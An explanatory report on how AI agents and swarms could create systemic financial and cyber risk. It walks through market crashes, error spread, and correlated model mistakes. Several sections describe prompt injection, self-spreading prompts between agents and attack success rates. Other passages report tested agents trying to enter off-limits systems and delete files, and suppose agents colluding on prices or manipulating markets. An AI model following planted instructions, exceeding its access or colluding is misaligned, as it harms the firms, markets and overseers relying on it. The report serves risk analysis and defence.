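# AI agents and multi-agent swarms as a source of systemic cyber and financial risk

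## What are AI agents and swarms, and when is a risk systemic?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as code, payments or trading orders. For example, an agent with the right permissions can make a bank transfer, while a chatbot can only explain how to make one. During 2025 and 2026, banks, brokers and insurers moved agents from trials into daily work. Many of these agents run on the same few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a handful of companies supply. Central banks and other regulators now ask whether a fault or an attack that starts with one agent could spread and disrupt a market, a payment system or a computer network that thousands of firms depend on. Economists call this kind of danger systemic risk because the failure would disrupt a whole system, not only the firm where it began.

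The concept is much older than AI agents. Simpler automated programs have already disrupted financial markets, and three episodes between 2010 and 2013 show, on a smaller scale, much of what people now fear from agents.

### Agents, multi-agent systems and swarms

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defines "agentic AI" in two ways in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The glossary defines it as systems designed to perform complex and extended tasks autonomously, "often making decisions and taking actions with limited human oversight". The main text is stricter and describes an agent as planning, reasoning and carrying out a high-level goal "independently". A system that drafts a decision and then waits for a person to approve it fits the glossary definition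 but arguably not the one in the main text. Most agents that banks describe publicly work under this kind of supervision, so the glossary definition is more useful.

An older trading algorithm follows a rule that a person wrote. In May 2010 the US fund manager Waddell & Reed sold stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) with a program set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. The rule was a bad one, but anyone who read it could work out what the program would do with any number it received. An agent starts from a goal in ordinary language, such as cutting a portfolio's exposure to oil. It reads news, filings and prices, drafts a plan, picks a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes three generations of financial automation: algorithms that follow rules,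 machine-learning models that predict, and agents. In this account, the generations differ mainly in how much of the work the machine takes over, and less in how clever the model is.

An AI agent acts on text that strangers wrote, so a false headline can influence a trading decision without a person checking it. So can a prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads that the agent then follows as an instruction. The Financial Stability Board notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. Agents are unlikely to start a crash by trading faster than everyone else, because high-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, act far faster than a large language model can produce an answer. The more plausible risk is that a large number of agents read the same story and reach the same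 conclusion within the same minute.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that affect one another through messages, shared files or a shared environment such as a market. Some are designed deliberately. The published trading systems examined in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) typically divide the work among an analyst agent, a researcher, a manager and a trader. Others arise unintentionally. If two banks each let an agent trade the same bond, the agents affect each other through its price, although neither bank designed the combined system or can inspect the other's agent.

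A swarm is a large group of agents working in parallel, usually towards one goal, with little or no central direction. A few hundred agents searching one company's network for weaknesses at the same time would be a swarm. Agents that trade for different customers of a retail broker are not a swarm, because the customers have different goals. But if one headline makes all these agents sell the same asset, its price will fall much as it would if a swarm were selling.

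### Three ingredients of systemic risk

Size alone does not make a loss systemic. A rogue trader cost the Swiss bank UBS about $2.3 billion in 2011, but payments, lending and markets continued as before. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, short-term lending between financial firms seized up around the world. The effects differed because of how other firms were connected to the one that took the loss.

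Common exposure means that many agents or firms depend on the same model, data or supplier, so one fault reaches all of them. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of an outage on any given day. If the causes are unrelated, on average one bank is down each day, and its customers go elsewhere. If all 100 depend on one supplier that causes every outage, they all go down together on about one day in 100. Each bank has the same outage rate in both cases, so it cannot detect the problem from its own record alone.

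Contagion is the spread of harm from one agent or firm to another through a link between them, such as a debt, a message, a login or a price. More links do not always mean more danger. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in a 2015 model of bank networks that dense connections absorb small shocks, because many banks each bear a little of the loss, but spread a large enough shock throughout the network.

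Feedback means that the response to a shock makes the shock bigger. A little arithmetic shows how sharply this can bite. Let some event push a price down by *s* per cent, and let every fall of 1% cause sales that push it down by a further *g* per cent. The total fall is then

*s* + *sg* + *sg*² + … = *s* / (1 − *g*).

A 2% shock ends as a 4% fall when *g* is 0.5 and as a 20% fall when *g* is 0.9. Once *g* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or someone halts trading. Real markets are more complicated, and *g* changes from minute to minute, usually rising when buyers step back.

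### A false tweet, April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell about 145 points, or roughly 1%, and the companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in market value. The Associated Press and the White House denied the story, and by about 1:13 p.m. prices had nearly recovered.

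This was an almost pure case of common exposure, because the traders were all reading the same account and did not need to influence one another. Many observers blamed programs that scan news for alarming words and trade on them. People also sold, and nobody has cleanly separated their effect from that of the programs.

The missing safeguard was a rule against trading on a report that only one source carries. No other news organisation had the story, which was a reason to doubt a claim about explosions at the White House. The Associated Press also lacked a second login check on its Twitter account, which Twitter began to offer the following month. A pause in trading would not have helped, since a fall of 1% is far too small to trigger one.

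### Knight Capital's 45 minutes, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker and market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares all day. It handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, its staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new type of order activated it. The function kept sending orders without registering that they had already been filled.

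In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling about 397 million shares. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Getting out of those positions cost it more than $460 million. Staff suspected the new software and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it worked, which left the old function running on all eight.

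The harm spread beyond Knight. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later found that in 75 of the stocks Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Other firms' programs, which had no faults, then traded at those prices. Researchers now call this propagation without compromise, meaning that harm spreads through systems that work correctly but act on a wrong price, record or message. This form of contagion is the hardest to spot from inside a firm because every log looks normal.

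The contagion also stopped, because within a week investors put $400 million into Knight so it could pay what it owed. A competitor took it over the next year. Without that money, the losses would have spread to the firms on the other side of Knight's trades and to the clearing house that guarantees those trades. The disaster was therefore confined to one company, but it was a near miss for the financial system.

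Two controls would have limited the damage at Knight. One is a hard limit, a cap on losses, positions or permissions that works outside the trading program and cannot be overridden by it. Knight had firm-wide capital limits but had not connected them to the account where the unwanted shares piled up. The other is a kill switch, a means of stopping a system at once and cancelling its unfinished actions. Knight's staff had no agreed procedure for disconnecting the faulty system and tried to repair it while it traded. Before the opening bell, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them. Wang and Saxena found a similar gap in AI trading agents. They checked the code of seven published designs, and none enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

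### The flash crash, May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume at any price.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon tried to resell them, because they do not like to hold anything for long. There were few other buyers, so the high-frequency firms sold largely to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only around 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling raised the trading volume, which made Waddell & Reed's program sell faster. The program created this feedback by treating volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when the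 volume came from traders trying to get out.

The fall then spread from futures to shares, as firms that profit from gaps between the two prices bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares. Other firms' systems paused automatically because prices looked wrong, which removed more buyers. By 2:47 p.m. the Dow was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, about 9%, and shares in a few large companies traded for a penny or for $100,000. Nearly $1 trillion of market value vanished for a few minutes. By 3:07 p.m. most of the sudden drop had reversed.

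How much blame each party deserves is still disputed. In a joint report in September 2010, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, said the large sale started the chain of events. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, over large orders he placed that day and meant to cancel. Both explanations still include the feedback but differ over what started it.

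The evidence is clearer on what ended the fall in futures. At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for only five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to rise. Individual shares had no such circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses trading when a threshold is crossed. The market-wide breaker required a fall of 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. even that would not have triggered it. A minimum price in Waddell & Reed's program would also have helped. US exchanges have since introduced a pause for single stocks, but in 300 runs of Wang and Saxena's simulated market, where AI agents sold in response to a false headline, the pause never started.

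### How much finance has handed to agents

In a 2026 survey of financial firms by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents said they were adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% past that stage, TechInformed reported. The survey counts adopters, so a bank with a single agent that sorts customer complaints counts as much as one whose agents handle payments. Financial firms mainly mention milder uses, such as the fraud detection and customer service listed in Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

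The Financial Stability Board's consultation report describes a large international bank that built an agent to look for new fraud patterns around the clock and write rules to catch them. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's rules against card fraud. The bank credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. The agent has no authority to put rules into force, and the bank's fraud analysts review and approve each one.

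Trading desks are even more cautious. The Board found "little evidence at present" that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Some firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate a signal and prepare the order. Some banks give their traders research agents that compare ways of hedging a position. Gong expects this "bounded autonomy" to last for the near term, with agents serving as supervised assistants and monitors, and executing orders only within narrow limits.

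An agent may be able to do things that nobody meant it to do, beyond its formal authority. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that in tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems that were off limits, and one agent tried to delete data files. Some banks also cannot quickly stop an agent that goes wrong. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures.

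Retail investors appear to be the boldest in delegating to agents. Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. In these accounts, the agent trades with the customer's real money. Compliance staff and risk managers oversee a bank's agent, but a retail customer's agent may have only its owner, who might check on it only occasionally. Robinhood had more than 26 million funded customers in late 2025, so the agentic accounts are still equivalent to well under 1% of its customer base. Systemic risk would be easier to judge from figures that the account count doesn't provide: the money in those accounts, the number of different models behind them, and their share of trading in thinly traded stocks, where a modest number of orders can move the price a long way.

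### How the concern reached the central banks

The FSB first assessed what AI might mean for financial stability in 2017, when the subject was mostly machine learning for credit scores and trading signals. Gary Gensler, then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Lily Bailey argued in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020) that firms would come to rely on similar data and models, and that this would make the financial system more fragile even if each model performed well on its own. By 2023 Gensler was chair of the SEC and was warning in speeches about herding, in which firms make the same decision because they get the same signal from one underlying model or data supplier.

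These arguments concerned predictive models. The FSB still focused mainly on such models in 2024, when it identified four weaknesses: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyber risk, and poor models, data and governance. Agents entered the discussion soon afterwards. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described two hypothetical futures for the technology in *Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2025). He suggested that agents told to maximise profit might converge on strategies that amount to coordinated market manipulation, feeding bubbles and crashes. He presented this as a possibility to prepare for and had no real example to cite.

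By mid-2026 the warnings had become more pressing. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England said publicly that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions among trading agents. The FSB opened its consultation on agentic and other AI the same month and published the final version, with twelve voluntary practices for firms, on 15 October.

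The emphasis had meanwhile shifted to cyberattacks. At the end of August 2026, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, warned the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies about the most advanced AI models (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He also warned them about a possible disorderly fall in markets. The AI warning concerned cyber risk, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

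## How does one agent's error or compromise spread to others?

Suppose a bank gives a chain of agents a long job, such as reconciling a day's trades, and each step is correct with probability *s*. If the steps succeed or fail independently and one mistake ruins the result, a job with *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. If each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time, and by the 69th step a mistake is more likely than not. At 99.9% per step, the same job succeeds about 90% of the time.

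### When checking repairs a chain

Real jobs succeed more often than this formula implies, because some mistakes are harmless and agents notice others along the way. If a check after each step catches a share *d* of the mistakes, and the agent redoes whatever the check rejects, the chance that a step leaves an uncaught mistake falls from 1 − *s* to roughly (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*). With *s* at 99%, a check that catches nine mistakes in ten raises the success rate of the 100-step job from 37% to about 90%, and one that catches half raises it to 61%.

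To catch an error passed from one agent to the next, a check has to compare the work with something outside the chain, such as tests for code or a second ledger for accounts. Suppose the first agent reads a loan book in thousands of dollars as if it were in dollars. The second agent computes the bank's exposure, the third picks a hedge and the fourth places the orders, and each does its own step correctly. A reviewer agent that checks the arithmetic at the end will miss the error unless it opens the original file. A review at that stage may also come too late, because a payment, unlike a draft, is hard to reverse.

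Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how far a false premise spreads in six widely used multi-agent frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks every agent did, even in some set-ups where one agent was assigned to review the others' work. Using a model of spread fitted to the results, the researchers estimated that an agent that had accepted the claim had at most a 2.5% chance per round of dropping it. They had put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents normally follow without question, so an error in an ordinary message would probably spread less.

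How far a false notice spread depended heavily on where it started. In two of the frameworks, a manager agent assigns work to the others. A false notice that started with the manager infected the whole system, while one that started with a worker reached infection rates of only 10% and 16%. Xie and colleagues also argue that correction gets harder with time. A correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step after 3.9. That measure counts work already built on the false notice, so it was bound to rise. It shows the size of the clean-up but not whether late corrections fail more often.

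### How much groups amplify errors

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple bound on how errors add up across agents. Suppose *n* agents each do one part of a task, each gets its part wrong with probability *e*, and any faulty part makes the whole task fail. If nobody checks the parts, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which is at most *n* times a single agent's failure rate. A coordinator that catches a share *d* of the faults lowers that multiple to at most *n*(1 − *d*). For example, five agents under a coordinator that catches 80% of faults are about as reliable as one agent.

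*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, and gave a single agent and each team the same computing budget.

| Organisation | Tasks completed | Extra work caused by failures (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent: agents work apart and a last step joins their results | 37.0% | 17.2 |
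| Decentralised: agents debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid: a coordinator plus direct exchanges | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Centralised: a coordinator checks all work | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The last column estimates how much extra computation the failures caused. The figure of 17 for independent agents can't mean 17 times as many mistakes, because the single agent already failed 53% of its tasks. In Kim and colleagues' count, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. Coordinators caught errors, cutting logical contradictions to 9.1%, from 12–19% for single agents, but the centralised teams needed almost four times as many turns to finish.

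The kind of task made more difference than how the agents were organised. In financial analysis, where agents can study filings and news separately, centralised teams scored 81% higher than a single agent. In a planning game where each move depends on the one before, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Banks do both kinds of work, and the reconciliation at the start of this section is closer to the planning game. The newest models in these tests were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

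More recent results suggest that a single faulty agent often does limited damage. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested six types of multi-agent system on questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error at one agent lowered the share of correct answers by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 16 to 27 points when every agent received the same error. Xie and colleagues found a more alarming result, but they counted agents that repeated a claim rather than wrong final answers. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the other agents still had the correct documents.

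Yu and colleagues also disabled one agent's function and tested ways to trace the resulting failure back to that agent. Picking the agent whose output had changed most was correct 43% of the time. A method that first subtracted the damage each agent had inherited from earlier agents was correct 77% of the time. A firm that investigates the agent with the worst output may therefore often miss an earlier agent where the error began.

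### Four routes between agents

Harm can also start with an attacker and reach agents that have no common task. Wang and Saxena describe six channels through which one agent's problem becomes a problem for another. Four of them carry harm from agent to agent. The other two, shared inputs and shared models, expose agents to the same source of harm even if the agents have no link to each other.

Messages between agents are the most direct route. Ten of the 15 trading designs that Wang and Saxena examined pass free text from one role to the next, so misleading text that the analyst agent accepts can reach the trader agent as the analyst's advice. A multi-agent system can also be more vulnerable than any of its agents alone. In experiments by Triedman and colleagues that Wang and Saxena cite, hostile web pages got multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o, an older model, to execute malicious code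 in 58% to 90% of trials. This happened even where no single agent fell for the same attack on its own.

Errors and compromises spread more slowly through shared memory and tools. An agent may save a note that another agent acts on days later, after staff have shut down the agent that wrote it. Cleaning up after an attack therefore means searching the saved files as well as stopping the agents. Four of the seven trading designs with published code write to shared memory without checking what they save.

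A shared environment is anything that some agents change and others read. In a market, it is the price. In StockAgent, a published design, each agent takes the price of the last trade as the market price, so one agent's trade changes what the others read. In a hospital, it would be the patient's record, where a wrong entry can pass from visit to visit because clinicians copy old text into new notes.

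The fourth route is through people who copy an agent's output. A lawyer pastes a chatbot's invented precedent into a court filing, or an analyst puts an agent's summary into a research note, and other agents then read the text as human work. Each copy makes the claim's origin harder to trace. All 15 trading designs produce written reasons for their decisions, which gives people plenty of text to copy.

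### Why isolating bad agents is only half a defence

Wang and Saxena distinguish infection from propagation without compromise, and the distinction applies across these routes. In infection, a planted instruction takes over an agent and makes it pass the instruction on, so each new victim also spreads it. In propagation without compromise, the effects spread without any takeover, as when Knight Capital's faulty orders affected other firms.

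Suppose an attacker controls one of 100 agents that trade the same share. If the attacker tries to infect the others through messages, a monitor can stop the attack by detecting the compromised agent and cutting it off before it sends any. A monitor that does this for half of all compromised agents halves the number of new infections. If the attacker instead has the agent dump shares, the price drops, and some of the other 99 agents sell because they were instructed to limit losses. Shutting down the first agent then changes little, since its orders have already gone through. The monitor won't find another compromised agent either, because the rest are doing what their owners asked.

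Only a control on the channel itself addresses this second case. Wang and Saxena's examples are circuit breakers for prices, a record of where each entry came from, and a rule that someone must verify a citation before using it. Capping how much each agent may sell would also help, but it would restrict agents that have done nothing wrong.

In Wang and Saxena's scheme, messages and shared memory spread harm by infecting agents, while shared environments and human relays spread it without compromising them. In practice, these categories overlap. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice, which agents passed on in messages because it looked like useful information, although none had been instructed to spread it. A scanner that searches messages for hidden instructions would have missed it.

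### When one compromised agent starts an outbreak

For infection, there is a standard way to ask whether the harm will die out. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of further cases that one case causes. Wang and Saxena apply it to agents as

*R* = *k* × *p*,

where *k* is the number of agents that read each message and *p* is the chance that a reader both follows the planted instruction and passes it on. If *R* is less than 1, each generation of infected agents is on average smaller than the last, and the outbreak ends. If *R* is more than 1, it can keep growing, though it may still die out early by luck.

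Call the probability of dying out *q*. An outbreak dies out only if every one of the *k* readers leads nowhere. A reader leads nowhere if it resists, which has probability 1 − *p*, or if it becomes infected but the outbreak it starts dies out in turn, which has probability *p* × *q*. For all *k* readers together,

*q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)ᵏ.

*q* is the smallest solution between 0 and 1, and 1 − *q* is the chance of a lasting outbreak. Wang and Saxena set *p* at 10.7%. At that value, doubling the readers per message from 10 to 20 raises *R* from 1.07 to 2.14 and the chance of a lasting outbreak from 14% to 85%.

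With nine readers, *R* is 0.96, so a lasting outbreak is impossible. However, the average size of an outbreak below the threshold is 1 / (1 − *R*), which here is 27 agents. A firm with 27 compromised agents would have a serious problem even if the outbreak then died out.

Only the product of *k* and *p* matters, so halving the chance that a model is deceived doesn't help if twice as many agents read each message. Wang and Saxena point to designs with a forum where every agent reads every post. In these designs, *k* grows with the number of agents, and if *p* is 10.7%, a forum of 11 agents is enough to cross the threshold.

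The model assumes that readers fall for the instruction independently and with the same probability, that no one removes infections, and that every message reaches only uninfected agents. The last assumption is realistic only at the start, because later many readers will already be infected. The value of *p* is also too high, because it comes from tests of whether an agent obeys a planted instruction, and an agent that obeys may still fail to pass the instruction on. If only half of the agents that obeyed passed it on, the threshold would rise from 10 readers to 19.

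Xie and colleagues derive a related condition for a fixed group whose members keep exchanging messages. A false claim spreads at first if *βρ* > *δ*. Here *β* is the chance that one message passes the claim on, *δ* is the chance per round that an agent drops it, and *ρ* measures how densely the group is connected (the spectral radius of the matrix that records which agents read which). In a group of six where everyone reads everyone, *ρ* is 5. The fitted values for such groups were 0.37 for *β* and 0.025 for *δ*, so *βρ* is 1.85, more than 70 times *δ*. The agents dropped the claim so rarely that almost any amount of contact would have been enough for it to spread.

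### How easily agents are infected now

The 10.7% is the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 in *LivePI* (2026), a test in which agents handle real but controlled email, chat, web pages, files and a cryptocurrency wallet. It was the lowest rate among the five models tested. The highest was 29.6%, and at that rate four readers per message would be enough for an outbreak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced their models from that test.

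The value of *p* varies even for a single model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers got through at least once within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. The value varies more between models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports attack success rates from 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 66.2% for GPT-5.2. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports lower rates from a public competition, ranging from 0.5% per chat for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors still got Opus 4.5 to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once.

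Newer models resist attacks much better. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The slightly older Opus 4.8 had scored 5.5%. If *p* were 2%, an outbreak would need more than 50 readers per message. But 2% is the success rate over 15 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt must be lower. If the attempts were independent, it would be about 0.13%, and the threshold would be roughly 740 readers. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, so the attempts probably weren't independent, and the true threshold lies between 50 and 740.

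Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that the earlier Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. These claims can both be true if they rest on different tests, since results for Opus 4.6 varied greatly depending on the test.

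Many agents also run on cheaper models. Across the models tested in *INFUSE* (2026), many of them small or old, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, and the rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was 41.9%. Suppose nine readers in ten have a *p* of 2% and the tenth has a *p* of 42%. The average is then 6%, and 17 readers per message are enough for an outbreak. An outbreak among agents that all run on the best current models looks unlikely except on very large broadcast channels, but in a mixed population the weakest models largely determine the risk.

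### Self-spreading prompts in the laboratory

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The Morris worm spread across the early internet within hours in 1988, and in 2003 the Slammer worm took about ten minutes to infect most of the machines it could reach. In 2024 three research groups showed that malicious text or images could spread between AI agents in a similar way. In Morris II, email assistants that received planted text leaked data and forwarded the text to other assistants. Agent Smith simulated up to a million agents, and one doctored image in one agent's memory spread through paired conversations to nearly all of them. Prompt Infection showed similar spread on a smaller scale, within a single multi-agent system. These studies used models now several generations old, and they are better evidence that such spread is possible than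 of how likely it is today.

A software patch removes the flaw that an ordinary worm exploits, but a self-spreading prompt exploits the ability to follow instructions, which is what makes an agent useful. Developers can lower *p* but have no known way to bring it to zero. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which attackers who adapted to the defence got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

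Later experiments track the spread over several generations. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents talk in pairs and keep files of notes and goals between sessions. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its saved files contained both the idea and instructions likely to make the agent spread it in its next session. This test is stricter than checking whether an agent obeys one planted instruction, and closer to what *p* should mean. In one example, the infection rate at the third hop was about 16%.

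*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to measuring *R* directly. Agents infected one another through the files they wrote and read, and in the first 15 time steps each infected agent infected 1.66 others on average. *R* then dropped below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained, and the number of infected agents grew roughly linearly. The spread was uneven among agents infected in the first 30 steps, with 43% infecting no others and the top 20% causing 62% of the further infections. The three worst spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly.

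This unevenness, which Wang and Saxena's model leaves out, makes an outbreak with the same average more likely to die out, because the first infected agent is probably not one of the few heavy spreaders. Assuming a negative binomial distribution, which epidemiologists usually fit to such data, the average and unevenness measured in this experiment give one infected agent about a 36% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. Wang and Saxena's formula gives 72% for the same average with ten readers. The unevenness also lets defenders prevent a disproportionate share of infections by screening the files of the few agents that everyone reads.

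### How researchers classify these risks

Groups of agents can also fail without an error or infection spreading between them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents may collude when people want them to compete. The report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely, including network effects, unstable feedback and security weaknesses that appear only when agents interact. Wang and Saxena mention experiments in which pricing agents arrived at prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. The harm came from the agents' incentives, without any message carrying a fault from one agent to another.

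*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) focuses on harm to large parts of society that nobody could predict from studying the agents one at a time. In an imagined electricity grid, agents that buy and sell power may herd, collude tacitly or produce chaotic prices. In an imagined welfare system, agents may end up scoring citizens although no one designed a scoring scheme. The paper does not estimate how likely these scenarios are. Using a variety of models would make it harder for one planted instruction to infect them all, but it would not guarantee stable prices, since the chaotic prices in the grid scenario come from agents that differ from one another.

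## Why might many separate agents fail at the same time?

Agents that never communicate can still make the same mistake at the same time if they have a common exposure, such as running on the same model or reading the same report. Banks and investors rely on independent errors partly cancelling out, which normally makes a large group more reliable than any one member. Common exposure weakens this protection, and the more closely the agents' errors are correlated, the less of it remains.

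### What a crowd of similar agents is worth

Suppose *n* agents each estimate the value of a share. Let *v* be the variance of each agent's error, a measure of how widely its estimates miss, and let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' errors. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated. If *r* is 1, they always rise and fall together. The variance of the error in the average estimate is

*rv* + (1 − *r*)*v* / *n*.

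The second part shrinks as more agents join. The first part doesn't contain *n*, so no number of extra agents can remove it.

The same expression gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth. The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of *v* / *m*, and setting the two variances equal gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1 / *r*. Even a correlation as low as 0.1 makes 1,000 agents equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

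The formula misses constant errors that all agents have in common. If every agent values every stock 5% too high, the error doesn't change *r*, which measures only errors that vary together, and averaging the agents' valuations doesn't remove it.

### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured *r* in a simulated prediction market, where traders bet on the answer to a question and the price serves as the group's forecast. Each agent started with $100 and bet on which of two answers was right. When ten agents all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the correlation between their errors was 0.70. In separate runs with four families of small models, agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. Ten such agents are worth

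10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12 ≈ 1.4

independent forecasters. More agents didn't help. In markets of 5 to 40 agents, the group was always worth between 1.41 and 1.48 forecasters, close to the ceiling of 1 / 0.68, or 1.47. The ten-agent market got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% that a single agent managed alone.

Much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a late stage of training that pushes a model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after this stage. In the larger version, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75, and forecasting accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. By these figures, two copies are both wrong on about 18% of questions, down from 20%. But when one copy is wrong, the chance that the other is wrong too rises from 64% to 80%, so a second copy is less useful as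 a check on the first.

The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, which models trained on similar web text are likely to share. Errors in forecasting a company's earnings may be less correlated. Begin and colleagues also found that giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

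### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using a different model for each agent helps only a little. In Begin and colleagues' tests, the correlation between different models was 0.40. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise that number above 2.5.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, with data on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, answered by 349 models and made up mostly of questions with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

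More accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. In the 71-model set, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models one standard deviation above average, the study's regression implies about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. In the larger set, a shared company and a shared base design each added about 7 points, and accuracy mattered less.

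Some of this pattern may come from the questions. Strong models mostly miss the hard ones, where one wrong answer may be especially plausible. A mistake in the answer key would also make two strong models appear to share an error, because both would give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a language model at random, used it to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Part of the gap is legitimate, since good rankings should agree about weak applicants. But if lenders screened borrowers this way, a shared mistake could deny the same people credit everywhere.

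Ross, So and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement for trading in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and subtracted from each decision the part explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. Averaging over any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021. By the formula above, averaging an unlimited number of such models would reduce variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. Wang and Saxena cite another study in which the stock-price predictions of eight language models moved together.

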